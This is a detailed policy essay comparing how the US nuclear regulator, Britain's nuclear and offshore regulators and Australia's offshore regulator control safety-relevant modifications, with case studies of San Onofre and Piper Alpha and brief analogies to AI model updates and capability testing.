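"Essentially the same" means within the margin of error of the calculation. Moving a computer program from a mainframe to a workstation, for example, might shift the answers by less than 1 percent. An operator that adopts a method the NRC has approved must use all of it, including its conditions. In one of the Nuclear Energy Institute's examples, an operator raises the assumed damping, the rate at which a pipe stops shaking after an earthquake, from 0.5 to 2 percent. This lowers the calculated stress, so the operator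 needs prior approval unless it adopts an approved method that uses 2 percent, along with all that method's other assumptions. Approval also applies only to a particular use, so an operator can't take a method approved for calculating stresses on components after a steam pipe breaks and use it to predict the temperature in the containment.

In Thompson's 1997 paper, SECY-97-035, the NRC's staff also held that an operator could not justify a change by comparing one method's result with another's. They took this position while accepting that better computers would produce methods that predict a plant's behaviour more accurately. The operator had to analyse the plant before and after the change with the same valid method, such as one the NRC had already approved.

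Suppose that a modification adds 3 pounds to the peak pressure, and that the operator switches at the same time from a method that gives 45 for the unmodified plant to one that gives 40. The new method gives 43 for the modified plant, which is lower than the 45 on file, so the modification appears to have made the plant safer. Either method, used both before and after the modification, would show the correct increase of 3, from 45 to 48 or from 40 to 43. AI developers can make the same mistake if they release a new model and revise a capability test together. A lower score for, say, knowledge of dangerous chemistry might then be due to the model or the test, and nobody could tell which without running the old test on the new model or the new test on the old one.

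The NRC now argues that many plants' reports still contain methods from their original licensing, and that operators may put off adopting better ones because they would have to apply for approval first. Its July 2026 proposal would relax this requirement for operators with approved modelling programmes. The complaint about old methods is fair, but a more accurate method often shows a larger safety margin, and somebody still has to decide whether the operator may use the extra margin. In 1999 the commissioners chose to give operators "only a small degree of flexibility" when results moved in the less cautious direction.

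### The 2026 proposal on risk numbers

The proposal's other amendment to 50.59 concerns the two criteria on likelihood. Operators now look at the frequency of the accident in question. A new paragraph, 50.59(e), would let them look instead at how the change affects the risk of the whole plant.

The proposal relies on two measures. Core damage frequency is the calculated number of times per year that an accident would seriously damage the reactor's fuel. Large early release frequency is the same figure for the worst of these accidents, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get away. Operators calculate both with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that takes each event that could start an accident and multiplies its frequency by the chances that successive safety systems fail.

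The NRC has used these measures in other decisions for years. Under its Regulatory Guide 1.174, an increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million per year counts as very small. An increase between one in a million and one in 100,000 counts as small, and the staff will normally consider it only if the plant's total stays below one in 10,000 per year. The staff would not normally accept a larger increase. Each threshold is ten times lower for large early releases.

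An invented case shows how far the two approaches can diverge. Take a plant with a core damage frequency of 20 in a million per year, which loses its main supply of water to the steam generators once every ten years. The backup systems are good, and the core suffers damage in only one such event in 100,000. These events therefore contribute one in a million per year to the total. A modification now makes them 30 percent more frequent:

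| Quantity | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of main water supply, per year | 0.10 | 0.13 | up 30 percent |
| Core damage from these events, per million years | 1.0 | 1.3 | up 0.3 |
| Core damage from all causes, per million years | 20.0 | 20.3 | up 0.3 |
| Large early releases, if one core damage accident in 20 leads to one, per million years | 1.0 | 1.015 | up 0.015 |

An operator that calculates the frequency of the event finds a 30 percent increase, three times what NEI 96-07 allows, and has to apply for prior approval. But the increase in core damage frequency is less than a third of the "very small" threshold, and the increase in large early release frequency is less than a sixth of its threshold. Based on these two risk figures alone, the operator could make the change without applying.

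Using the risk numbers gives the more sensible answer here, because the event is a nuisance that the plant handles well. But the result depends heavily on the threshold. The NRC's explanation of the proposal refers in one place to "small" changes in the two measures and in another to "a very small" increase, and the limits for those terms in Regulatory Guide 1.174 differ by a factor of ten. If the higher threshold applied, the core damage limit alone would allow this plant to lose its main water supply eleven times as often, or more than once a year.

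The proposal has other conditions that should prevent this. The operator would have to maintain defence in depth (several independent layers of protection between a fault and a release) and safety margins (the gaps between what the plant will experience and what its equipment can withstand). The operator's risk model would have to cover the change in full, and the NRC would need to have accepted that model in an earlier application. The six criteria on dose, new kinds of failure, barriers and methods would still apply.

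Operators could also keep using engineering judgement instead of the new route. The existing test is stricter for some changes and looser for others. For example, if a rare accident almost always ended in core damage, a 9 percent increase in its frequency could pass the existing test but breach a risk threshold. Operators would choose whichever test their change passed, so in practice the option can only reduce the number of applications. That is the aim of the proposal, but it also means that a change the existing test allows will never need approval because of the risk model.

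The NRC asked the public whether the new route would work for plants with digital control systems. Software is harder to represent in a risk model than a motor. Engineers have long records of how often motors burn out, but software fails when it meets conditions its designers got wrong, rather than by wearing out. Every copy may also contain the same error, so engineers have no comparable failure rate to use. The problem would be more severe for an AI model.

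### Status and objections

In August 2026 the NRC estimated that it would publish the final rule in December. It had not done so by late October, and operators must use the existing criteria until it does. The NRC's guide to applying those criteria is still the third revision of Regulatory Guide 1.187, issued in June 2021. The agency has drafted a fourth revision to go with the proposed rule.

Some objections were about the pace. The Illinois and Massachusetts attorneys general asked for more time to comment. In a filing on the last day, State attorneys general (2026) then pointed out that the NRC had proposed three other interrelated rules within two weeks. In *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, Judi Greenwald, president of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, counted eight proposals with comment periods in July and August. The proposal that contains the 50.59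 changes runs to more than 550 pages, so 46 days gave outsiders little time to check how a new risk threshold would work.

Under a new threshold, a lot also depends on the operator's judgements about defence in depth and safety margins. In the water supply example, those two judgements keep an operator from treating a fault once a year as acceptable. If they are vague, operators will probably decide most cases by the numbers, since an engineer can defend a number more easily than an impression.

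### New reactor types

Operators of today's large reactors analyse a fixed list of accidents under cautious assumptions, and the eight criteria measure how far a change departs from those analyses. Some developers of new reactors derive much more of their safety basis from a probabilistic risk assessment. They may have no fixed list of this kind, in which case it's unclear what would count as a "previously evaluated" accident.

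For these plants, the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.261 in June 2026. According to the Federal Register notice, the agency endorsed, with clarifications, a January 2024 Nuclear Energy Institute method as an acceptable alternative to the 50.59 criteria. The alternative is open to plants licensed under two related pieces of industry guidance for reactors not cooled by ordinary water. To use it, an operator must request an exemption from 50.59 and propose licence conditions to support the new method, so the NRC reviews each plant's change-control arrangements once, at the start. An AI regulator might face a similar choice, because a consent test can only measure departures from the kind of safety basis the developer has written.

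### Grading by the worst result

In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to every nuclear site licence. Licence condition 22 governs modifications and experiments that may affect safety. The operator must classify each one by its safety significance, document why it is safe and, where appropriate, divide the work into stages. If ONR specifies, the operator needs its consent to begin the work or to move from one stage to the next.

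The condition does not prescribe the classes, so operators write their own schemes. ONR can require them to submit parts of these schemes for approval. The schemes usually classify a modification by how bad the result could be if it were wrongly conceived or badly carried out. A modification that could then lead to a serious release of radioactive material goes in the top class. It gets the most independent checking, and the operator normally needs ONR's agreement. One that could do no nuclear harm even if badly carried out needs little more than a local signature.

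The US and British systems treat the replacement valve motor differently. A US engineer predicts that the valve will take two seconds longer to close, the dose will rise by 4 rem, and the motor will be about as reliable as the old one. Based on that prediction, the operator goes ahead without prior approval. A British engineer starts by supposing that the prediction is wrong. The motor might be too weak to close the valve against the flow from a broken pipe, or an electrician might wire it backwards. If the valve then stayed open in an accident and the plant had no second valve to close, the modification would belong in a high class, however confident everyone was that the motor would work.

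The main argument for the British approach is that engineers predict a change's effect from the same understanding of the plant that the regulator worries may be wrong. If they have misunderstood the new part, they will predict a small effect, and under 50.59 a small predicted effect means that nobody outside the company checks the change beforehand. The best-known case is San Onofre, a Californian plant whose replacement steam generators wore out far faster than its engineers expected. Grading a change by the worst result it could have doesn't depend on engineers correctly predicting how it will turn out. They only need to know what the equipment protects against, which they usually do.

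The approach takes a lot of effort because many well-understood jobs on important equipment end up in a high class. It also often misses gradual erosion. Ten modifications with harmless worst cases may each slightly reduce the same margin, and the dose criterion in 50.59 would at least register each reduction. The operator still does the grading, so an engineer who can't imagine the valve sticking will put the job in too low a class.

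The British question may be easier to answer honestly for AI models. A test based on predicted effect would have passed OpenAI's June 2025 update to o4-mini, which the company soon withdrew. A scheme like condition 22 would have required OpenAI to consider what the model could do if the update went wrong. But for a capable, widely used model, the answer might be serious for almost any retraining, and a scheme that puts every update in the top class is no better than requiring consent for everything.

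## Replacements called equivalent: San Onofre and digital controls

Many changes to a power station are replacements, and engineers often argue that a new part makes no real change because it does the same job as the old one. American nuclear guidance accepts this argument in two forms, which Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015) distinguish for the NRC in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*. A replacement is "identical" (purchasing departments say "like-for-like") if it comes from the same supplier with the same design, materials and manufacturing process. Fitting it counts as maintenance, so 50.59 does not apply. An "equivalent" replacement differs in some way but affects no design function. It counts as a change, although the operator can screen it out.

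The argument is fairly safe for a pump seal. It gets much harder for a 640-ton component, or for a computer program.

### New steam generators at San Onofre

Southern California Edison ran two reactors at San Onofre, near San Clemente, each with two steam generators. Inside each generator, hot radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin, upside-down U-shaped tubes and boils the clean water around them. The steam drives the turbines. The tube walls are part of the barrier that holds in radioactive material.

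The original generators, in service since the early 1980s, were deteriorating. In 2004 Edison ordered four new ones from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. The whole project was expected to cost about $680 million. The old and new generators were both 65 feet 6 inches tall and 22 feet across at the top. But each new one weighed 643.6 tons, 23.6 more than its predecessor, and held 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process To Replace* (2014). The new tubes were made of a more corrosion-resistant alloy, and Mitsubishi had redesigned the anti-vibration bars, which sit between the tubes to keep them from shaking.

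In a letter written while the design was under way, Southern California Edison called the problem with those bars "perhaps the most critical issue at this time", because more than 180 tubes at another American plant had shown wear after a single operating cycle. Neither company had a plan to solve the problem. Meanwhile, the design went ahead on a "like-for-like replacement concept", using the old generators' response to an earthquake.

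In its formal paperwork, Edison treated the replacement as a change rather than an equivalent. It screened the change, found adverse effects and went on to a 50.59 evaluation. Only three items reached that stage, all concerning methods of analysis. Edison wrote "N/A" for the seven criteria on physical changes and "no" for the eighth, on methods. It needed amendments to the operating limits on tube inspection and repair and on peak containment pressure, which the NRC approved in June 2009. Edison carried out the rest of the replacement on its own authority. This was normal practice. Since 1989, 53 of the 65 American plants with steam generators had replaced them under 50.59, and only six replacements had followed a licence amendment.

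Edison's specification also required the supplier to provide an engineering evaluation justifying replacement without NRC approval, as the environmental group Friends of the Earth later pointed out. The NRC replied in its *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (October 2015) that a company may design a change to stay below the threshold, since a change that meets none of the criteria still protects the public adequately. That is hard to reconcile with the NRC's usual position that 50.59 does not determine whether a change is safe. Dapas and colleagues state both views in the same document. A specification like Edison's also gives the supplier a reason to keep the figures in the safety analysis report unchanged, but a machine can change a good deal without altering those figures.

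### The leak and the closure

On 31 January 2012, a tube in one of Unit 3's new generators began to leak after 11 months of operation. It was leaking about 75 gallons a day and the rate was rising, according to Southern California Edison's *Edison Document Tube Wear*, and the operators shut the reactor down. Edison estimated the dose to a member of the public at 0.00005 millirem, one two-millionth of the yearly limit.

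After the leak, inspectors found that more than 100 tubes in Unit 3 had worn against their neighbours. Eight failed a pressure test, so they could have given way in some accidents. Inspectors also found the same kind of wear on two tubes in Unit 2, which had received its generators a year earlier and was already shut for refuelling.

The cause was fluid-elastic instability. Above a certain flow speed, the steam and water moving past a tube add energy to its vibration faster than friction removes it, so the tube swings more and more widely. Designers used bars to stop tubes from swinging sideways, out of the plane of their U, and assumed that the same bars would stop movement within the plane. At San Onofre the bars pressed on the tubes too lightly to do that, and Mitsubishi's computer models had miscalculated the flow, so the real margin was much smaller than predicted. Dapas and colleagues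 describe it as the world's first known case of in-plane instability in a steam generator.

The NRC sent Edison a confirmatory action letter, which recorded what the company had agreed to do before restarting either reactor. In October 2012 Edison proposed to run Unit 2 at no more than 70 percent power for up to 150 days and then inspect the tubes again. NRC staff asked how the tubes would meet the integrity requirement at the full power the licence allowed. In April 2013 Edison responded by applying for a licence amendment that would cap the unit at 70 percent.

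Friends of the Earth had petitioned for a hearing, and in May 2013 the NRC's Atomic Safety and Licensing Board ruled that the confirmatory action process was in effect a licence amendment. The public may request a hearing on an amendment but not on ordinary oversight. On 7 June Edison announced that it would permanently close both reactors. The NRC's commissioners then vacated the board's ruling because the closure had made the dispute moot, so the ruling is not a precedent.

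### Whether Edison needed consent

Official bodies looked at the case for more than three years without agreeing on whether Edison should have applied for an amendment before it installed the generators.

| Who | When | Conclusion on the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| NRC inspection team and follow-up | July and November 2012 | Edison had reviewed the major design changes properly, apart from a minor violation in its records |
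| Licensing board | May 2013 | None, because it ruled only on the restart process |
| Inspector General | October 2014 | No assurance that NRC inspectors were right in 2009 to accept that Edison needed no amendment |
| NRC staff review | March 2015 | No amendment needed, and 50.59 had no bearing on the design error |
| Director of the NRC's reactor office | October 2015 | Edison's decision not to apply was consistent with the rule |

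The staff review treats the 2012 team's reports as having settled that no amendment was needed, but the NRC Office of the Inspector General found that the team never documented an answer on whether one was needed.

In the 2009 inspection, three people sampled 35 items of Edison's paperwork, only one of which covered the Unit 2 generators. The inspector who reviewed that item was on roughly his second 50.59 inspection. He spent two or three days on the item and found nothing wrong. The Inspector General's staff later compared Edison's screening with the safety analysis report and counted at least 14 changes in methods of analysis that the screening did not mention. When shown some of these, the inspector said that today he would issue a violation if Edison could not justify leaving them out.

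One of the methods that Edison did list shows how hard it can be to judge whether two methods are the same. Edison's engineers had replaced ANSYS, a program for calculating stresses in metal, with a rival called ABAQUS. The two agreed to within 1 percent in test cases, so Edison treated the switch as an adjustment to its existing method, which requires only that the results match. The NRC held that ABAQUS was a different method, which needs prior NRC approval for the intended use. Follow-up inspectors closed the matter because other plants had used ABAQUS for similar calculations. One of them said that "tubes are tubes and metal is metal", but he conceded to the Inspector General's staff that he had not looked for explicit approval of the intended use. The region later cited the NRC's licensing of the Comanche Peak plant, where engineers had used ABAQUS to analyse ruptured pipes. The director's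 decision accepted that the method had approval for the intended use, but two NRC specialists had thought the inspectors should not have closed the issue.

The criterion on methods did not apply to the calculation that failed, the one for the flow around the tubes. An inspector on the 2012 team explained that the safety analysis report did not describe how engineers had calculated the flow in the original generators, so Edison could not have departed from the described method. Manufacturers treat such details as trade secrets, and San Onofre's report contained few of them.

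The staff's answer is probably right on the wording of the rule, but the Inspector General is right that nobody did the work needed to be sure. The acting head of the reactor office told the Inspector General's staff that he couldn't determine whether an amendment was needed, and the NRC decided not to investigate further because the plant had closed.

Perhaps the more important question is whether an application would have exposed the flaw. The region's former administrator thought it would have raised the right questions. Edison's design allowed steam to make up 95 percent of the flow's volume in places, while no other plant exceeded 90 percent, and he said a reviewer would have noticed the difference and asked about it. His former deputy said the NRC would not have approved the design under any conditions. Both were speaking with hindsight. The NRC's review guidance on tube vibration was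 vague at the time, and reviewers who repeated the industry's calculations might have reproduced its error. Still, a reviewer could have noticed the unusually high steam content without knowing what harm it would do.

A former director of the reactor office disagreed with both men. He argued that 50.59 was never meant to stop a company buying bad equipment, and that the plant shut down safely as intended. The NRC rated the design failure at Unit 3 as having low to moderate safety significance, which supports his view of the harm done. His argument is weaker as a defence of the threshold, because wear had already left eight tubes unfit for some accidents before anyone, including Edison, knew of it.

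Dapas and colleagues proposed a better comparison for future generators, in which reviewers and inspectors would first ask whether a design falls within the range of designs that have worked or is a justified extrapolation from them. If neither is true, they would examine the calculations in detail. Flow conditions in the San Onofre generators appear to have been outside that range, although the generators had the same outer dimensions and function as the ones they replaced.

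### One program in every channel

American reactors built in the 1970s and 1980s had analogue controls made up of relays, dials and circuits that respond directly to a voltage. Spare parts are increasingly hard to find, and digital equipment can be more reliable and can test itself. Replacing analogue controls with digital ones looks like a clear case of a new part doing the same job as the old one.

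Digital controls can undermine redundancy, because channels that run the same program can fail together. Suppose that four channels measure the pressure in a reactor, and the protection system shuts the reactor down if any two of them read too high. Each channel fails once in 1,000 occasions, independently of the others. The system fails only if at least three channels do, which happens about four times in a billion. An operator then installs the same program in all four. The program contains an error that causes a failure once in 100,000 occasions, and since every channel is processing the same event, all four fail together. The error is a hundred times rarer than the failure of a single channel, but it makes failure of the whole system about 2,500 times more likely.

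A software common-cause failure occurs when one error defeats all the redundant channels at once. Hardware can fail this way too. The four San Onofre steam generators shared a design and a modelling mistake, and the wear appeared in both reactors. But worn parts tend to fail at different times, whereas identical programs given identical inputs do not. Digital upgrades can add a related weakness by combining the functions of several separate devices in one.

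Operators applied 50.59 inconsistently to these upgrades, partly because the 2002 industry guideline mixed advice on designing digital equipment with advice on applying the rule, and partly because nobody had settled whether new software was adverse in itself. A marked-up discussion draft from the Nuclear Energy Institute (2016) shows both positions. The proposed text would have let engineers cite a program's operating history and testing during screening. According to a margin comment, however, software counts as adverse, and evidence of its dependability belongs in the 50.59 evaluation. The dispute was partly about what the NRC would see, because operators need not report changes that screen out.

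The disagreement continued for years. In comments on a later draft, the NRC (2018) objected that several worked examples ended in "screens out" after covering only one aspect of the change. It argued that such an example could show at most that the change did not screen in on that aspect.

### The 2020 guidance for digital changes

The outcome was Appendix D to NEI 96-07, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020). The guidance treats most digital changes to redundant safety systems as adverse, because software slightly raises the chance that all channels will fail together. But it does not treat a change as adverse merely because it introduces software, replaces one program with another or swaps a switch for a touchscreen.

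Some changes can still screen out, such as replacing an analogue pressure transmitter with a digital one that reads one input, sets one output and feeds an existing circuit. The operator may conclude that the new transmitter introduces no common-cause failure if engineers can test it comprehensively, its developers followed a good process, it has a long operating history, and it can fail only in ways the old one could. Using different software in each channel also avoids the common-cause objection.

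For a change that screens in, the operator has to judge how likely a common-cause failure is without a usable failure rate. Appendix D offers a "qualitative assessment" for this. Engineers consider three things:

- the design of the modified equipment, including features that limit what an error can do
- the quality of the process that produced it
- the operating experience of its software and hardware

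Strong evidence of one kind can make up for weak evidence of another. For example, thorough testing and an analysis of untested states may compensate for a short operating history.

The result is a single finding that the likelihood of failure either is or is not "sufficiently low." This means much lower than the likelihood of failures the safety analysis report considers, such as the failure of a single part, and comparable to that of common-cause failures it leaves out, such as design flaws and maintenance errors. Engineers then use the finding to answer the four criteria on the likelihood of accidents and malfunctions and on new kinds of either. San Onofre raises doubts about using design flaws as a benchmark, since a flaw that nobody had considered affected all four generators there. Engineers also weigh the evidence without a formula, so two competent teams could reach opposite findings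 on the same equipment.

The guidance rules out the qualitative assessment for changes where a mistake would do the most harm. Operators should not rely on it when replacing the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down, or the system that starts the emergency equipment. They also should not rely on it when changing the internal logic of either system, including the voting between channels.

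### What has to match

Whether a replacement counts as equivalent depends on which properties the engineer compares. The comparison should start with the properties the safety analysis relies on, and the old part's performance matters less. In one of the Nuclear Energy Institute's examples, an emergency diesel generator starts in 10 seconds, and the safety analysis assumes 12. A new relay that delays the start to 12 seconds screens out, even though the generator is slower than before, while one that delays it to 13 seconds screens in.

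The parts must also match under accident conditions. Appendix D gives the example of replacing instantaneous readings with readings averaged over time. In normal operation the two would be almost the same. If the pressure suddenly dropped, the average would lag, and the protection system might act late.

Equivalence also depends on how a part can fail. A digital controller could do everything the old one did, faster and more accurately, and still not be equivalent if its three neighbours run the same program, because one software fault could disable all four. An engineer comparing one old unit with one new unit would miss this. San Onofre raises a harder problem, since no list of properties to compare can include failures that nobody has seen yet. The best available substitute is to stay within the range of designs that have already worked.

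Under the 2016 draft, a digital replacement could count as equivalent if the vendor, hardware, firmware, application software and configuration data were all identical, so a new version of a program fails that test. The final guidance warns more generally that a digital replacement for digital equipment may behave, respond or fail differently. Even a one-line edit can change what a program does in a state that it enters once in ten years. For a new version to be equivalent, somebody has to show that its outputs, timing and failures match the old version's in every respect the safety analysis relies on, which takes more than testing the corrected feature.

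The version that engineers compare a revised method of analysis with also matters. After San Onofre, NRC staff found a misleading sentence in NEI 96-07 that Edison had quoted in its evaluations. Operators could read it as letting them compare a revised method with the previous revision instead of the one in the safety analysis report. If each revision gives a result 1 percent lower than the last, every revision is "essentially the same" as the one before, but the tenth gives a result almost 10 percent lower than the one the NRC accepted.

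When a company updates an AI model for every user at once, an error in the update resembles a common-cause failure. The error reaches every copy, and no older copy is left running that could expose it or take over.

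## Material change to an offshore safety case

At San Onofre, the generators kept their outer dimensions and function, but the engineers' reasons for trusting the tubes changed. Britain's offshore rule focuses on that kind of change. The operator of an oil or gas platform needs consent for a material change, which is roughly one that disturbs the argument on which the regulator accepted the platform's safety case. A change can do this even if no calculated result gets worse.

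### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea north-east of Aberdeen, started production in 1976. Its designers had kept the most dangerous equipment away from the control room and the living quarters. Between 1978 and 1980 its operator, Occidental, converted the platform to process gas as well, which put the gas compressors next to the control room. The walls between them could hold back a fire but not an explosion.

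On 6 July 1988 a maintenance crew on the Piper Alpha platform took one of its two pumps for condensate, a light liquid that forms when gas cools, out of service. They removed the pump's safety valve and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. When the other pump stopped that evening, the night shift started the one under maintenance because nobody had told them the valve had been removed. The escaping gas exploded, broke through the walls and wrecked the control room. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the pipeline network they shared with Piper Alpha, which fed the fire, and the heat then burst the gas pipelines. The disaster killed 167 people, and 61 survived.

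Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and made 106 recommendations in 1990. He found that the government's inspections of the platform had been too superficial to test its safety, and he recommended requiring every operator to submit a safety case. The first safety case regulations followed in 1992.

Two changes contributed to the disaster, and today's consent rule would have applied to only one of them. The gas conversion would almost certainly have counted as a material change, because it put a new explosion hazard beside the room where the crew would have to manage an emergency. A regulator reviewing it would have had an obvious reason to ask about the walls. But operators don't ask a regulator for permission to overhaul a valve, so the protection has to come from the operator's own system for telling one shift what another has taken apart. The safety case has to describe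 that system so the regulator can judge whether it looks adequate, but the regulator doesn't review each use of it.

### Regulation 24

The current rule is regulation 24 of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015). The operator must revise its safety case "when appropriate" and when the regulator directs it to. Most revisions take effect without anyone else's approval. A revision that makes a material change takes effect only after the operator has sent the regulator a version with the proposed changes clearly marked and the regulator has accepted them.

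The operator must send that version at least three months before it intends to make the revisions, or six weeks before for a combined operation. In a combined operation, two installations work together closely enough for one to affect the other's risks. The regulator can shorten either period. For oil and gas, the regulator is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) acting jointly with the Secretary of State.

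Regulation 24 restricts changes to the safety case document. It indirectly controls changes to the platform too, because operators must run the platform as the current safety case describes. The 2015 regulations define the current safety case as the accepted one, together with revisions that the regulator has accepted or that needed no acceptance. If an operator installs a large new gas compressor and adds it to the safety case without waiting for acceptance, the old text still applies and the platform no longer matches it.

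An operator may begin work on a major modification before acceptance, but running the installation with the modification in use is a breach, according to HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, a note for inspectors written under the previous regulations. The NRC took much the same position in 1999, when it let reactor operators install equipment at their own risk while an application was pending.

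The Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Framework Diagram* (2021) gives the timetable for a review. By day 15, a manager has checked the submission and may return it if it has little chance of acceptance. Specialists then assess it, raise problems and consider the operator's replies, and the regulator decides between days 86 and 90. The specialists don't have to reassess anything the regulator accepted earlier. This keeps the review proportionate but makes it easier to miss a modification that undermines an old assumption elsewhere in the safety case.

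### The basis on which the regulator accepted the case

The regulations don't define "material change". HSE explains in paragraph 291 of L154, its guide to the regulations, that a change is likely to be material if it "changes the basis on which the original safety case was accepted" (quoted in *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change*, by the trade body Offshore Energies UK (OEUK)). This includes changes to the basis for the operator's decisions about controlling risk, and any change that requires a review of whether the controls on major hazards are adequate. Physical modifications and changes in how the operator manages the installation can both be material if they are significant enough.

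To apply this, the operator has to work out what its safety case argued. Suppose the case argued that a gas fire cannot trap the crew because shutdown valves cut off the gas supply within 45 seconds, the gas left in the pipes burns out within 20 minutes, and a protected refuge keeps everyone safe for an hour while the platform's emergency team organises an evacuation.

A replacement valve that closes in 55 seconds lets out a little more gas. The fire might last 21 minutes, still far less than an hour, so the argument still holds and the operator can probably go ahead without consent. If the operator connects a second gas pipeline that could feed a fire for 70 minutes, the argument fails, even though the existing valves and the refuge work as before. The operator might also cut the night crew so far that nobody is left to form the emergency team the argument relies on. No equipment would change,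 and the calculated risk of death might even fall because fewer people would be on board. The operator would need consent for the pipeline and very probably for the smaller crew.

The test concerns major accidents, which the 2015 regulations define to include fires, explosions, losses of well control and releases of dangerous substances that could kill or seriously injure people, as well as serious structural damage and the failure of a diver's life support. A change that only raises the risk of someone slipping on a staircase falls under ordinary workplace safety law. The test covers software because the regulations list computer programs among the parts of an installation that can be critical to safety.

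Finding the basis of acceptance can be harder than the refuge example makes it look.

According to the HSE note for inspectors, assessors use their professional judgement to decide whether to accept a safety case, and acceptance does not guarantee that the installation is safe. The operator has to "demonstrate" various things in the case, which in the note means showing them, not proving them. HSE also accepts a case based on the information in it, without verifying that information. Acceptance therefore rests partly on the assessors' judgement, and an operator reading the case ten years later may have to guess which claims mattered most to the assessors.

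### Examples, from yes to no

OEUK's guidance, which covers only production installations, gives examples of changes. Each has a default answer to whether the change is material, on a five-step scale (yes, likely, possible, unlikely, no), followed by the factors that could alter that answer. The scale is useful because the answer for the same job can differ between platforms. For example, an extra pump might be trivial in an open area but material beside the refuge. HSE still lists its own information sheet on the subject, *Material change to a safety case* (Offshore Information Sheet 3/2011), among its guidance.

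The regulations explicitly classify a few changes. Moving a production installation to a new location to operate it there is always a material change, and so is converting one to a non-production use, such as housing workers. Well operations, including drilling, are never material changes. A blowout is among the worst offshore accidents, but the regulations cover wells separately, through notifications to the regulator and examination by an independent expert.

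Australia uses a similar test, and its regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), gives further examples in *Safety Case Lifecycle Management* (2018). The table places these examples, the British rules and one decommissioning example on OEUK's scale. Neither regulator grades its own examples this way, so the middle grades are approximate.

| Change | Consent needed? | Source |
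|---|---|---|
| Moving a production installation to a new location | Yes | UK regulations |
| Converting a production installation to another use | Yes | UK regulations |
| Modifying the plant to raise production, if the safety case doesn't provide for it | Yes | NOPSEMA |
| A major reorganisation that significantly affects risk controls | Likely | NOPSEMA |
| Working farther from the coast, so that emergency arrangements must change | Possible | NOPSEMA |
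| Using many more or much larger vessels during decommissioning than the safety case covers | Possible | McKay and Sentance |
| Turning a little-used store room into a gymnasium | Unlikely | NOPSEMA |
| Replacing a fire-water pump with an identical one | No | NOPSEMA |
| Drilling a well | No | UK regulations |

Even for a gymnasium in the accommodation block, NOPSEMA expects the operator to assess the risk through its management-of-change process, the internal procedure for reviewing modifications. Reorganisations range from new job titles, which normally require no action, to restructuring that affects who looks after safety-critical controls.

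A replacement pump treated as identical has to actually be identical. NOPSEMA describes a crane whose main hoist motor failed while it was lowering a 50-tonne piece of equipment, when the load was about a metre above its landing position. Part of the load broke loose and killed a member of the crew supervising the lift. A week earlier, somebody had replaced the motor with one that looked very similar and fitted in the same position but had very different torque. As at San Onofre, the old and new parts matched on the features that people had compared.

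Some changes require a new safety case rather than a revision. Under the 2005 regulations, an owner who temporarily converted a mobile drilling unit to produce oil could revise the existing safety case if production would last no more than 90 days. HSE required a new safety case for longer production.

### When the hazard falls

Operators have had particular trouble with this test when closing platforms down. *Guidance for UK Safety Case Compliance for Offshore Installations in Late Life* (McKay and Sentance, 2018) describes an industry project that collected six operators' experience in half-day sessions. One of its aims was to save money, because an operator that planned badly might have to submit its safety case several times to cover successive material changes.

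Decommissioning changes a platform's risks. Once the crew has flushed out the oil and gas, the platform no longer needs fixed gas detectors, and it needs less lifeboat space as people leave. But large vessels come alongside for long periods, contractors who don't know the platform replace its regular crew, and people carry out procedures that nobody there has done before. The accepted argument was mostly about controlling fires and explosions, so an operator that removed the gas detectors and kept the old argument would have a safety case that no longer matched the platform's risks.

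Operators may also change how they assess risk at this stage. While gas is flowing, many calculate the chances of fires and explosions numerically. McKay and Sentance say a numerical assessment may no longer be the best tool once the gas has gone, and that an operator wanting to stop using one should consider discussing it with HSE before submitting the safety case. Stopping changes the basis on which the operator makes decisions about risk, even if the platform itself stays the same.

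### Australia and Norway

Australia's legislators put a longer list of triggers into the law itself. Under the *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024* (2024), in force since 12 June 2025, an operator must submit a revised safety case as soon as practicable in any of these circumstances:

- The technical knowledge behind the safety case has become outdated, so that the case no longer covers what it should.
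- The operator proposes a modification, or decommissioning, that the safety case doesn't adequately address.
- A series of proposed modifications would together significantly change the risk of a major accident.
- The operator proposes a significant change to its safety management system.
- A pipeline is to carry oil or gas of a different composition from the one in the safety case.
- The activities on the facility will differ from those in the safety case.
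- The facility has lost, or will lose, a control that the safety case identifies as critical to safety.
- The risk to people at or near the facility has risen significantly, in one step or several.

Much of this resembles the British idea. In its 2018 guidance, NOPSEMA says a significant change is likely to be one that changes the basis on which it accepted the safety case. It also interprets "modification" to mean only a change that could affect major accident hazards, so the gymnasium does not count.

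The trigger about outdated knowledge goes further than anything in 50.59, because it can apply even when the operator has changed nothing. NOPSEMA's example is a safety case that assumes a certain rate of leaks from pipes and vessels, and is weakened when experience across the industry shows that leaks are more common. A British operator should probably reach the same result through its duty to revise the case "when appropriate", but the Australian text makes the requirement harder to overlook.

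The trigger about lost controls is new. According to the *Explanatory Statement* (2024), it clarifies when an operator must revise its safety case, and the regulations as a whole include recommendations from a 2021 review of offshore safety. An operator doesn't have to revise the case if the control is out of service for testing, if the operator has stopped the activity that the control relates to, or if NOPSEMA agrees in writing. In an industry briefing, NOPSEMA (2025) said the trigger applies when there is "a change to a control measure critical to safety", but the legal text covers only "loss or removal". A fire pump that now delivers a third less water has been neither lost nor removed, so its decline would have to fall under another trigger, such as a significant increase in risk.

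NOPSEMA can also consent to work that departs from the safety case, but only if it is satisfied that the work won't create a significant new risk or significantly increase an existing one. Its policy in 2018 was to give this consent only in extraordinary circumstances, such as an urgent response to a major accident, and not to operators that could have planned ahead. The 2018 guidance sets 30 days as the normal period for assessing a revised safety case, a third of the British period.

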